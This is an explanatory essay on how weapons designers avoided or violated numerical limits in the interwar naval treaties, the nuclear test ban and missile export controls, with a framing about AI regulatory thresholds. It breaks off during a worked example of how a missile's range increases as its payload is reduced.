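# How Engineers Design Around Technical Cutoffs in Arms Control, and What That Implies for AI Capability Thresholds

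## What a technical cutoff is and how designers respond to one

Arms control agreements restrict the weapons that countries may build, test, sell or use, and many set a numerical limit. The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 capped the size of warships by standard displacement, a ship's weight when fully equipped but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Lawmakers and companies have since set similar limits for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations pose a systemic risk, and some AI companies have set capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do.

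A technical cutoff, or threshold, is a numerical line with different obligations on either side. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, describes a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts more scrutiny on whoever exceeds it. Such lines are common in ordinary law. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. In arms control, weapons engineers backed by a government treat the cutoff as one more design requirement.

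### Why negotiators choose a number

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while what a standard requires is decided afterwards, usually by a judge. For example, "no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard.

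Standards are a particular problem in treaties because there is seldom a judge to interpret them. Chayes and Chayes (1993) note in *On Compliance* that international law generally offers no compulsory way to settle what a treaty means, so a government acting in good faith can hold to its own reading and try to persuade the others. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, for example, required certain radars to stand "on the periphery" of the national territory but gave no distance. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border. It was debatable whether that counted as the periphery, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this silence encouraged the Soviet decision to build the next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. A numerical limit, such as 200 kilometres, would have made clear whether the earlier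 radars were allowed.

A number is also easy to bargain over, since the two sides can adjust it until both accept it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, drew on cases from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties and concluded that clear, simple lines help agreements last, because each state knows what to expect of the others. Their best examples are flat bans such as "no gas". A cutoff is a little less simple than a ban, but governments can use one when they want to keep some of the weapons. Scharre and Lamberth add that the parties must be able to comply with the line and verify it. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare were clear but collapsed because submarines could not in practice fight within them.

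American negotiators wanted detailed treaties because detail left less room for interpretation. Their treaties grew from the two or three pages of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty to a strategic arms treaty, signed in 1991, the size of a telephone book. But a treaty that restricts specific things implies that everything else is allowed. "Precision generates loopholes", Chayes and Chayes write, with the US tax code in mind.

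In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) had 450 law students and lawyers write legal opinions on whether an invented treaty limiting certain satellites applied to a new one. The treaty's wording was specific for some participants and more general for others. The new satellite either differed only slightly from earlier ones or followed a kind of orbit that the drafters had not foreseen. Under the specific wording, participants readily restricted the familiar design and allowed the novel one, an effect of nearly five points on a seven-point scale. Under the general wording, they tended to restrict both. Instructions to advise a government that badly wanted the satellite hardly changed which conclusion they reached. Participants were writing for a prize, however, and a government under military pressure may read a treaty less scrupulously. The result still matters for cutoffs because every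 numerical limit depends on a definition of what it applies to, and an engineer can design around the definition as well as the number.

### The counted quantity and the danger

The counted quantity is what the rule measures, and it is rarely the same as the danger that worries the negotiators. The two nearly coincide in the American law that limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, because the lead is the poison. The danger from most weapons is harder to measure. Nobody can put a figure on a fleet's power to start or win a war, so negotiators use the weight of its ships instead.

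*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives two reasons why any threshold is imperfect: most risks rise smoothly but a threshold splits them into two categories, and the threshold has to be based on something people can measure. It also gives three practical tests for the quantity a threshold uses, which apply to missiles as well as AI models. The first is how early anyone can know the value, since a builder cannot take precautions during construction based on a figure that is available only after deployment. The second is how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether experts agree on the method. The third is whether outsiders can check it. If regulated organisations decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may decide that it does not.

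A rule can pass all of these tests and still fail to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. Chayes and Chayes mention the international whaling convention, whose members complied fully with their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Nobody in that story cheated. Avoidance, unlike violation, stays within the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, and it is much harder to complain about. In a 1930 Supreme Court case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that, where the law draws a line, "you intentionally may come as close to it as you can" without passing it. The Nixon administration used avoidance when American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese imports. World trade rules forbade import quotas, so American trade lawyers invented an arrangement under which Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their own sales. Chayes and Chayes think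 states rarely violate treaties wilfully, and much more often design an activity to fit the letter of a treaty while others argue about its spirit.

### What a designer can do

Suppose two countries share a lake, and each fears a fast raid by the other. They agree that no patrol boat may have an engine of more than 1,000 horsepower. The limit is on horsepower, but the danger is a raid that arrives before the defenders are ready. Engineers in each country can respond in six ways.

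- Stop just under the line: the navy orders every boat with a 990-horsepower engine.
- Move capability into something uncounted: a lighter hull lets 990 horsepower drive the boat as fast as 1,300 drove the old one.
- Trade one limited parameter for another: if the treaty bars only boats that exceed 1,000 horsepower and also carry more than 20 soldiers, the shipyard builds a 1,500-horsepower boat with 20 seats.
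- Leave the regulated category: the fast boat enters service as a rescue launch.
- Leave an upgrade margin: the shipyard puts the 990-horsepower engine on mounts and a gearbox that can take 1,500, and stores the bigger engines ashore.
- Measure under favourable conditions: the navy rates an 1,100-horsepower engine on a hot afternoon with a clogged air filter, and it reads 990.

Stopping just under the limit is ordinary compliance. A navy that wanted 1,500 horsepower and settled for 990 has a slower boat, which was the treaty's purpose. It becomes avoidance when the navy uses the lighter hull to regain the speed. The clogged filter could be either avoidance or violation, depending on whether the treaty specifies the test conditions.

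An upgrade margin is capacity left in a compliant design so that its owner can later upgrade it past the cutoff with little effort. This makes verification difficult. Under a limit on installed horsepower, for example, every boat can be legal on the day of inspection, but the danger depends on how quickly its owner could swap in more powerful engines, which the limit does not restrict.

Drafters can block some of these responses in advance. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) discusses trading under rules for AI developers. The money a developer spends on a model and the computation it uses usually rise together, but a developer can separate them through its choice of training data, since machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computation, while human-written data is expensive and takes none. The paper recommends setting a limit on each and applying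 the rule when either is exceeded. On the lake, that means banning any boat with more than 1,000 horsepower or more than 20 soldiers, which makes the 1,500-horsepower boat illegal however few seats it has.

The test ban's negotiators also blocked a change of category. Their 1974 limit applied only to weapons tests, but both countries had also used nuclear explosions for industrial purposes. In 1976 they therefore signed a companion treaty that put the same 150-kiloton limit on single "peaceful" explosions. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes the treaty's purpose as preventing circumvention of the weapons limit.

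Some categories are easier to design around. The ABM treaty, in its traditional reading, barred tests of space-based missile-defence "components". In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test space-based defences, and a legal unit in the Defense Department cleared each test, usually because limited power or some other design feature kept the item from working as a component. Chayes and Chayes accept that the unit applied its rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and outsiders could not necessarily see the limiting features. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on those terms.

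### Measurement error and safety margins

A verifier can rarely measure the counted quantity directly, so its estimate may differ from the true value. This difference is called measurement error. Suppose observers on the far shore estimate engine power from a boat's wake, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 horsepower. A legal boat with 990 horsepower will appear to exceed the 1,000-horsepower limit about 46% of the time, so twenty such boats would produce about nine apparent violations per round of observations. An illegal boat with 1,150 horsepower will appear legal about one time in fifteen.

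Either side can respond with a safety margin. A cautious designer forgoes some permitted capability by building to 800 horsepower, two standard deviations under the limit, so that only about 2 per cent of readings exceed 1,000. A cautious verifier makes no accusation until a reading reaches 1,200. This protects compliant designers equally well, but it allows some capability that the treaty forbids, because a boat with 1,100 horsepower escapes accusation five times out of six. An engineer who learns the verifier's margin can build to 1,100 and expect to get away with it.

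Averaging four independent readings halves the scatter, but averaging does not reduce bias. If the observers worked out their formula on boats of a different shape, all their estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and more readings will only make them more confident. American analysts had this problem when they estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests from seismic waves. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) traced incorrect claims of Soviet cheating to a failure to account properly for differences between the two countries' test sites. Van der Vink and Paine report that even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, but all were within the scatter expected from tests at or below it. The testers also could not predict exactly how large an explosion would be, so the treaty allowed for one or two slight,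 unintended breaches a year in what people called the "whoops" clause.

How much error is tolerable is partly a political question. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, notes that whether a treaty is verifiable depends on judgments about what risk is acceptable and what noncompliance is significant. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives an example of how far those judgments can diverge. One proposal would have accepted a ban on making nuclear explosive material as adequately verifiable if inspectors could detect secret production of more than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. Production just under that limit, about 1 per cent of the stockpile a year, would hardly affect the military balance, but it would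 be enough for at least 1,000 weapons a year, which a president would find hard to defend to the Senate. SIPRI's chapter favours judging breaches by their military significance, because a strict reading of every clause leads to false alarms and disputes more quickly than it improves security.

### Clustering at the line

Clustering at the line means that an unusual number of designs or tests fall just on the permitted side of a cutoff. Suppose a treaty limits boats to 1,000 horsepower, and that without it a hundred boats would have been spread evenly between 500 and 1,500. About five would have fallen between 950 and 1,000. If shipyards build fifty-five in that range under the treaty, the limit is shaping their designs.

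The cluster may be a sign of gaming, but the fifty extra boats also have smaller engines than their navies wanted. Whether the rule failed depends on what else went into those boats. The absence of a cluster doesn't rule out gaming, because if the fastest boats have all become rescue launches, the statistics for patrol boats may show no cluster.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms that learn by trial and error and copy profitable rivals, under a legal limit on how much risk they may take. When the rule became clearer and easier to measure, the share of firms whose actual risk was just inside the limit rose from 0.367 to 0.411. In the regulator's readings, that share rose from 0.281 to 0.403, nearly three times as much, because better measurement also detected firms that were already there. Consumer harm also rose, from 0.175 to 0.202 on the model's scale.

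When the regulator began adjusting the limit and its audits in response to what it saw, harm fell to 0.194 but clustering barely changed, at 0.409. Varying the audits unpredictably and adding a check for harm itself brought harm down to 0.177, with 0.380 of the firms still just inside the line. He chose the model's costs and payoffs by hand rather than estimating them from a real industry, so the figures are not predictions about shipyards. They do show that counting designs near the line is a poor substitute for measuring harm.

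Any real cutoff therefore raises four questions. What did the rule count, and how closely did that track the danger that motivated it? What did engineers build in response, including anything outside the category or ready for a later upgrade? Who measured, with what error, and could the other side check? How did the danger change? The last question requires evidence from outside the rule, such as how far the missiles could actually fly. Compliance records can't answer it, just as the whaling quotas couldn't.

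## Warship tonnage under the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the great powers immediately stop building battleships. The United States was planning a fleet larger than Britain's, and Japan wanted eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. Britain would once have outbuilt both, but the war had left it nearly bankrupt. In February 1922 these three countries, with France and Italy, signed a treaty that capped the size of each warship and the total weight of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Two more treaties, signed in London in 1930 and 1936, extended and amended it.

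### The limits and the unit of weight

The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited capital ships to 35,000 tons each and their guns to 16 inches in calibre. An aircraft carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons, and any other warship, in practice a cruiser or something smaller, up to 10,000. Neither carriers nor cruisers could have guns larger than 8 inches. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 apiece. The treaty also set national totals for carriers, but the negotiators gave up on totals for cruisers because Britain believed it needed 70 of them to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted.

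A limit in tons requires an agreed way to weigh a ship, because a ship's weight, called its displacement, changes with what it carries. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history blog, explains that the obvious method was to count some fraction of each ship's fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. The American delegates objected because their ships might have to fight across the Pacific, and every ton of fuel counted would leave a ton less for guns and armour. If the limit were 10,000 tons with fuel included, an American cruiser with 2,500 tons of oil would have 7,500 tons left for everything else, while an Italian cruiser built for the Mediterranean, with 1,000 tons of oil, would have 9,000.

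The delegates agreed to measure ships by standard displacement, the weight of the complete ship with its full crew, ammunition, provisions and war stores but "without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Reserve feed water is the fresh water a steamship carries to top up its boilers. Like fuel, more of it is needed on longer voyages. Excluding both reduced the American disadvantage but did not remove it, because a long-range ship still needed a bigger hull to hold its oil. No ship ever went to sea in its standard condition, but later treaties kept the definition. The 1930 treaty, reproduced on the naval gun reference site NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, applied it to every surface warship, and the copy of the 1936 treaty at the National Library of New Zealand has almost the same wording.

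Each navy decided for itself what "complete" meant. In January 1931 a member of Parliament, Commander Bellairs, asked how other countries calculated tonnage. According to Hansard (1931), the record of British parliamentary debates, the Admiralty allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings but did not know what other navies allowed. It also did not know how many rounds per gun or how many days' food and water they counted.

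The weights involved were small. The Japanese cruiser Mogami had a crew of 850, who would count for about 120 tons at the British rate. Its fifteen main guns had 150 rounds each, which weighed roughly 170 tons in total, based on the shell and charge weights on NavWeaps. Counting only half the rounds would have cut the ship's declared weight by about 1 per cent.

### The ceiling becomes the norm

The negotiators based the 10,000-ton cruiser limit on Britain's existing large cruisers, the Hawkins class. Soon 10,000 tons was the usual size for new cruisers in every navy.

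The treaty gave navies reason to build cruisers right at the 10,000-ton limit. It set no national total for cruiser tonnage, so a navy that built smaller cruisers saved no quota and would have to send them against larger opponents. The treaty also defined a capital ship as any warship, other than a carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or had a gun above 8 inches. A 10,500-ton cruiser would therefore have counted as a capital ship, and apart from a few listed exceptions, nobody could lay down a new capital ship for ten years.

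Within three years, governments were proposing new cruisers. *Naval Construction* (1924), a cable report in New Zealand's Evening Star, listed eight for the United States, six each for Japan and France, and two for Italy. It also described a design by the British naval architect Sir George Thurston that kept to 10,000 tons and would fire a broadside of 2,246 pounds, compared with 600 for a wartime light cruiser. An American officer, Captain Knox, warned that the new ships would "make a mockery of the Washington Conference" by upsetting the agreed ratios and bringing back expensive competition.

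Designers did not always reach the 10,000-ton limit. Pensacola, the first American treaty cruiser, displaced 9,100 tons and carried ten 8-inch guns. A ship's exact weight is uncertain until it is afloat, so designers who refused to exceed the limit risked leaving some tonnage unused.

The new norm was awkward for Britain, which was constrained by money. Seventy cruisers of 10,000 tons each would have meant 700,000 tons of new ships. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) describes Britain's proposal at a 1927 conference in Geneva to keep a few heavy cruisers and build the rest at 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns. Seventy ships of that size would still have come to 525,000 tons. The American plan was for a total of about 250,000 tons, and the conference failed.

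In London in 1930, as the world economy collapsed, the powers agreed to limit cruisers. The treaty divided them by gun calibre at 6.1 inches. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers with bigger guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and each country also had a tonnage total for light cruisers. A light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons, the old ceiling, until the 1936 treaty lowered the limit to 8,000. The 1936 treaty also banned capital ships under 17,500 tons, so that no one could build another 10,000-ton cruiser and call it a small battleship. Its signatories could therefore build no cruiser or battleship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, which made it much harder to pass off a ship that straddled the categories as either.

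### Weight that did not count

The 1922 treaty let Britain build two new battleships immediately, to match the latest American and Japanese ones, and these became Nelson and Rodney. They help show whether the 35,000-ton limit reduced fighting power, because Britain had just designed a ship without that limit. The G3 battlecruiser, four of which the Admiralty ordered in October 1921, would have weighed 48,000 tons, carried nine 16-inch guns and steamed at 32 knots. Nelson also had nine 16-inch guns and a similar armour scheme, but it weighed about 10,000 tons less and steamed at 23 knots.

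Much of the weight saving came from legitimate engineering, which Naval Gazing describes in detail. Designers grouped all three turrets forward, so the thickest armour had less length to cover. They made the hull a full deck taller, which reduced the stress on it and let them use lighter structure. They also used stronger steel, aluminium fittings, and Douglas fir decks instead of teak. Because the ship was built so lightly, its own guns damaged it when they fired too far aft.

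The protection against torpedoes was less straightforward. It relied on a layer of water inside the hull, with an empty space outside it. The British held that this water was not part of the ship's standard load and so did not count. Filling the spaces added 2,870 tons, about 8 per cent of the treaty limit, which put the ship 23 inches deeper in the water and slowed it by about a third of a knot. The British reading was strained, because the definition of standard displacement excluded only fuel and reserve feed water and included whatever stores a ship was meant to carry in war. The Admiralty evidently thought so too, because it tried to hide the arrangement from the other powers, though most of them noticed it.

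American designers had a similar problem with two unfinished battlecruisers, Lexington and Saratoga, which the treaty would otherwise have required the United States to scrap. To save money, the negotiators had included an exception that let each country convert two such hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, 6,000 more than the ordinary limit. The conversions still came out at almost 36,000 tons, and getting under 33,000 would have meant installing half the engine power, which would have made the ships about 7 knots slower.

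The US Navy relied on a treaty clause that let the powers add up to 3,000 tons to "existing tonnage" for protection against aircraft and submarines. The drafters apparently had mid-life refits in mind, but the United States applied the clause to ships it was still building, and no other power successfully contested this. Naval Gazing notes that the navy listed the two carriers at 33,000 tons "with an asterisk" for nearly their whole careers. Leaving out the added weight also kept 6,000 tons of the American carrier allowance free for other ships.

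The 1922 treaty counted only ships above 10,000 tons as aircraft carriers, so smaller ships did not use up any of Japan's 81,000-ton carrier allowance. The Japanese navy therefore planned Ryūjō at about 8,000 tons, with a light hull and no armour. Builders laid the keel on 26 November 1929.

The London treaty, signed on 22 April 1930, closed the gap while Ryūjō was still on the slipway. It replaced the old definition of a carrier with one that covered any surface warship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The treaty took effect on 27 October 1930, eleven months after the keel-laying and five months before the launch. The new definition made no exception for ships already under construction, so Ryūjō counted as a carrier from then on.

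The drafters also looked for related gaps. NavWeaps reproduces clauses that forbade landing decks on existing capital ships and allowed them on no more than a quarter of a country's cruiser tonnage, which kept a navy from creating a second carrier force out of ships classed as capital ships or cruisers. Ryūjō was the only carrier of its kind that Japan completed.

Ryūjō turned out badly. After laying the keel but before launching the ship, the navy doubled its planned number of aircraft to 48 and added a second hangar above the first. This made the ship, with its light, narrow hull, top-heavy. After two rounds of ballast, bulges and repairs, its standard displacement was 10,400 tons, above the threshold it was designed to stay under.

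### Germany's 10,000 tons

Germany had not signed the Washington treaty but was bound by the Treaty of Versailles, which let it replace its old battleships with ships of no more than 10,000 tons. The Allies assumed that nothing better than a slow coastal defence ship would fit in that weight. Versailles did not limit the calibre of the new ships' guns, although an Allied commission had the authority to regulate their armament.

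German designers first considered a slow ship with heavy armour and a fast one with little. They then built the Deutschland class, with six 11-inch guns, diesel engines and a speed of 26 knots. Cruisers that obeyed the Washington limits could not match those guns, and most battleships of the time were too slow to catch the ships, which the British called pocket battleships. Welding over 90 per cent of the hull, instead of riveting it as was usual, saved 15 per cent of its weight, and the diesels saved further weight. The guns alone would have made Deutschland a capital ship under the Washington treaty, but Germany was not a party to it, and Versailles allowed the ship as a replacement for a battleship.

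The Allies tried to stop the ships once they learned the details. Germany offered to halt work in return for admission to the Washington system with 125,000 tons of capital ships. Britain and the United States favoured concessions, but France refused to reopen Versailles, and the Allies could not cite any rule that the design broke.

Germany's three Deutschland-class ships broke the 10,000-ton limit set by the Treaty of Versailles. Germany declared each at 10,000 tons, but actual displacement grew from 10,600 tons for Deutschland to 11,550 for Admiral Scheer and 12,340 for Admiral Graf Spee. Welding and diesel engines, which any navy could use, explain how designers fit so much into the hull, but the declared tonnage was still false.

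### Mogami

Mogami was the most ambitious of these designs, and the Japanese Naval Staff fixed its declared weight before anyone had drawn the ship. By 1930 Japan had used up its allowance of twelve heavy cruisers. According to Navypedia's *MOGAMI light / heavy cruisers*, a page in an online warship encyclopedia, the replacement rules let Japan build 50,955 tons of light cruisers by the end of 1936. That was enough for five ships of 10,000 tons, but the staff preferred six, four at 8,500 tons and two at 8,450, for a total of 50,900.

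The Japanese navy then asked for a ship with most of a heavy cruiser's capabilities on 8,500 tons. The designers were to start from the plans of an improved version of Japan's latest heavy cruiser. They had to provide fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, armour that would keep 8-inch shells out of the magazines, and a speed of 37 knots. The design also had to let the navy quickly replace the triple turrets with twin 8-inch ones.

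To save weight, the designers welded the hull, built the superstructure in aluminium, and installed ten boilers instead of the twelve in earlier heavy cruisers. The 1931 design still came to 9,500 tons, 1,000 more than Japan declared, and the finished ship displaced 11,169 tons on trials.

The Japanese cruiser Mogami had too weak a hull and too tall a superstructure. In March 1934 the Japanese torpedo boat Tomozuru capsized because it was top-heavy, and the navy checked the stability of its whole fleet. On Mogami and its three sisters, the builders lowered the superstructure and removed the planned aircraft hangar. These changes did not strengthen the hull. Mogami's gunnery trials cracked its welds, and the hull deformed in even a slight sea. Soon after entering service, Mogami and its sister Mikuma ran into a typhoon that damaged them so badly that the navy stopped work on the other two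 and redesigned the class. Engineers replaced the most heavily stressed welds with rivets, strengthened the hull lengthwise and added large bulges for stability. Standard displacement rose to 11,200 tons and speed fell to 35 knots.

The navy used the upgrade margin in 1939 and 1940, when it gave the four Mogami-class cruisers ten 8-inch guns each. The change broke no treaty, because the naval treaties that bound Japan had expired at the end of 1936. According to NavWeaps, the old triple turrets closely resembled the navy's 8-inch mounting, adapted to hold three guns, and some were reused on the Yamato-class battleships. The navy also switched the next two cruisers, the Tone class, to 8-inch guns during construction. These six ships gave Japan 18 heavy cruisers, as many as the 1930 treaty had allowed the United States and six more than it had allowed Japan.

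Mogami therefore both avoided and violated the treaty's limits. The treaty did not limit how easily a navy could change a ship's turrets, so designing the ship to take 8-inch guns was lawful. The 8,500-ton figure was false once the design reached 9,500 tons.

### How much weight a navy could hide

Each power had to report the standard displacement, length, beam and mean draught (the average depth of the hull below the waterline) of its new ships, but no treaty inspector could board a ship to check the figures. The dimensions allow a rough check on the reported displacement, because a ship's weight can be calculated from the volume of its hull under water. A foreign observer can measure length and beam from a good photograph, but draught is much harder to use because it depends on the load.

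Leaving fuel out of declared tonnage, in response to the American objection, made the unit fairer between navies with different ranges but harder to check from outside. The cruiser Mogami illustrates the difficulty. Its hull was 198 metres long and 19 wide at the waterline, and a ship of that shape sinks by about a metre for every 2,700 tons. The gap between its declared weight and its weight on trials therefore amounted to about a metre of draught. But the ship also carried up to 2,300 tons of oil, which could add 85 centimetres and was not part of the declared figure. An observer who saw the cruiser riding a metre too deep could not have known whether the extra weight was fuel or a false declaration.

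In a comment under the 2018 article, Naval Gazing estimated that a navy could report a false draught and hide "maybe 30% overweight", beyond which the cheating became increasingly obvious. The estimate is one person's informed judgment with no calculation behind it, but the ships fit it fairly well.

| Ship | Declared standard tons | Actual standard tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutschland | 10,000 | 10,600 | 6% |
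| Lexington | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |
| Admiral Scheer | 10,000 | 11,550 | 16% |
| Admiral Graf Spee | 10,000 | 12,340 | 23% |
| Mogami | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 29% |

The table uses 11,000 tons for Mogami because a ship on trials normally has some fuel aboard. Lexington belongs in a separate category because the United States had a legal argument for the ship's extra 3,000 tons, while there was no such argument for the other four ships.

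The 29 per cent discrepancy in Mogami's tonnage was poorly hidden. When British naval intelligence passed on the ship's published figure in 1935, the Royal Navy's director of naval construction replied, "They must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying." He knew how much guns, turrets and boilers weighed, and could see that the published armament and speed did not fit the published weight. But Britain had only a suspicion. The treaties had no procedure for confirming it, and British officials could not weigh the ship.

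Understating a ship's weight also gained a country more under a national total than under a limit on single ships. Japan counted its four Mogami-class cruisers as 34,000 tons of its allowance, but at 11,000 tons each they came to 44,000, a difference large enough for another cruiser.

### Did the race stop or move?

The United States, Britain and Japan laid down no battleships between 1923 and the end of 1936. Britain cancelled the four G3s and never ordered the four ships with 18-inch guns that were to follow. The United States converted two of the six battlecruisers it had under construction into carriers and scrapped the rest. The 35,000-ton limit was also hard to get around by much, because a battleship's guns, armour and engines all add weight. Nelson gained 8 per cent by not counting the water in its hull protection, but it was still 9 knots slower than the G3 design.

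Naval Gazing defends the treaties by arguing that they limited even the navies that cheated. The cutoff gave those navies a declared figure to stay near. A navy that had to describe its ship as 10,000 tons might build it at 12,000, but an opponent would much rather face that ship than one of 20,000 tons with 10-inch guns.

The same article concludes that the treaties halted the arms race, but it also argues that the American and British governments would not have tolerated a new race anyway, and that fleets would probably not have been much larger without the treaties. If that is right, the treaties deserve less credit for the battleships that were never built, because budget limits would have prevented many of them. Britain's G3 orders are some evidence against this argument, but Britain had placed them as a fallback in case the Washington talks failed, and they do not prove that Parliament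 would have paid for the ships. The treaties' best-supported achievement is the narrower one of making each government confident that the others were stopping too, which no government could have done by limiting its own budget.

Captain Knox was right that competition moved into cruisers, though on a smaller scale than in capital ships. The London treaty allowed the United States, Britain and Japan a combined 435,200 tons of heavy cruisers, a little under a third of the 1,365,000 tons of capital ships the Washington treaty allowed them. Including light cruisers, they were allowed 871,350 tons. After three years of failed diplomacy, the American share came to 323,500 tons, well above the 250,000 that the United States had proposed for itself in 1927. Britain accepted 339,000, far less than the half a million it had wanted.

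From 1922 to 1930, the naval treaties limited the size of each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, and navies built up to the size limit. A cap on total cruiser tonnage in 1930 stopped the spread of 10,000-ton cruisers, because a larger ship now left less tonnage for the next one. Japan responded by understating the weight of its ships, which was riskier than building to a permitted maximum and produced hulls that cracked.

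The system broke down over the ratios. Japan had calculated that it needed 70 per cent of its rival's strength to win in Japanese waters, but the capital ship totals allowed it only 60. At the last conference, which opened in London in December 1935, Japan proposed abolishing battleships and carriers and asked for parity in everything smaller. When Britain and the United States would not change the ratios, the Japanese delegation walked out. Italy had laid down two new battleships in 1934, and France had responded in 1935 with another, the Richelieu. The 1936 treaty kept limits on the size of individual ships but dropped the national totals.

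## The 300-kilometre, 500-kilogram line in missile exports

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six allies founded in April 1987, limits what its members sell to other countries, whereas the naval treaties limited what their signatories could build. Its limits are based on a weapon's performance instead of its weight. The strictest controls cover any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

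The founders wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, they took 500 kg as the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 km as the minimum distance for a strategic strike. The 300 km figure suited some regions better than others. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Proliferation of Delivery Systems* (1993) puts Seoul less than 50 km from the North Korean border and Jerusalem about 350 km from the nearest point in Iraq.

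### What the regime controls

The MTCR is a voluntary arrangement, not a treaty. Its 35 members agree on common guidelines and a list of equipment called the annex, and each applies them through its own export laws. The guidelines leave every decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government, and no member can veto another's sale. The regime has no penalties, although American law requires sanctions against some exporters.

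Category I of the annex covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and engines, and the factories that make them. Governments are supposed to approach these sales with "a strong presumption to deny", whatever the buyer wants them for, and not to export the factories at all. Category II covers missiles and drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload, along with many materials and components that also have civilian uses. Governments have more freedom to approve these exports.

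Category I covers space launchers, research rockets, cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones if they can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. A slide from NASA's *MTCR Scope* sums up the principle as "Capability regardless of name/kind". An exporter therefore gains nothing by calling a missile a space launcher. But crewed aircraft are exempt, and in 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment noted that every country suspected of seeking weapons of mass destruction already had military aircraft it could adapt to deliver them. Those aircraft typically carried 2,000 to 4,000 kg.

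The definitions also block some of the measuring tricks that the naval treaties left open. In the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), range means the greatest distance the design allows, with full propellant, in still air and on the best trajectory. Operational restrictions don't count, so an exporter cannot bring a missile under 300 km by programming it to stop short. Payload includes the munition, its fuzes, and any supports and decoys that can be removed without weakening the missile. The naval powers never agreed on a similar list of what a "complete" ship included.

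In January 1993 the members extended the regime to missiles meant for chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter than nuclear ones. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that tens of kilograms of a biological agent, spread as effectively as possible over a city, could in theory kill or injure as many people as a nuclear weapon. No practical payload limit would cover a weapon that light, so the guidelines also presume denial for a missile of any range and payload if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends it for such weapons. In legal terms, this added a standard, which requires judgment, to the existing rule on range and payload. The Arms Control Association notes that judging an importer's intentions is harder and more subjective than checking a missile's performance.

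### Trading payload for range

A rocket's range depends mostly on its speed when the propellant runs out. The same missile reaches a higher speed with a lighter warhead, so it can fly further. The annex therefore requires governments to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload when they review an export.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. *ISKANDER-E Tactical Ballistic Missile System*, a page from the Russian state arms exporter Rosoboronexport, lists a missile that weighs 3,800 kg at launch and carries a 480 kg payload up to 280 km. The calculation assumes 1,951 kg of propellant and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. Neither number is on the page, but together they reproduce the advertised range.

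The missile weighs 3,800 kg at launch and 1,849 kg once the propellant is gone, a ratio of 2.055. Its final speed is the exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of that ratio:

2,300 × ln(2.055) ≈ 1,657 m/s

If there were no air and the Earth were flat, a projectile launched at 45 degrees would travel its speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity:

1,657² ÷ 9.81 ≈ 280,000 m, or 280 km

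With 100 kg less payload and the same engine and propellant, the missile weighs 3,700 kg at launch and 1,749 kg at burnout, when its speed is now higher, at about 1,723 m/s. It flies 303 km.

| Payload | Range of the same missile |
|---|---|
| 700 kg | 238 km |
| 500 kg | 276 km |
| 480 kg | 280 km |
| 380 kg | 303 km |
| 200 kg | 352 km |
| 100 kg | 385 km |

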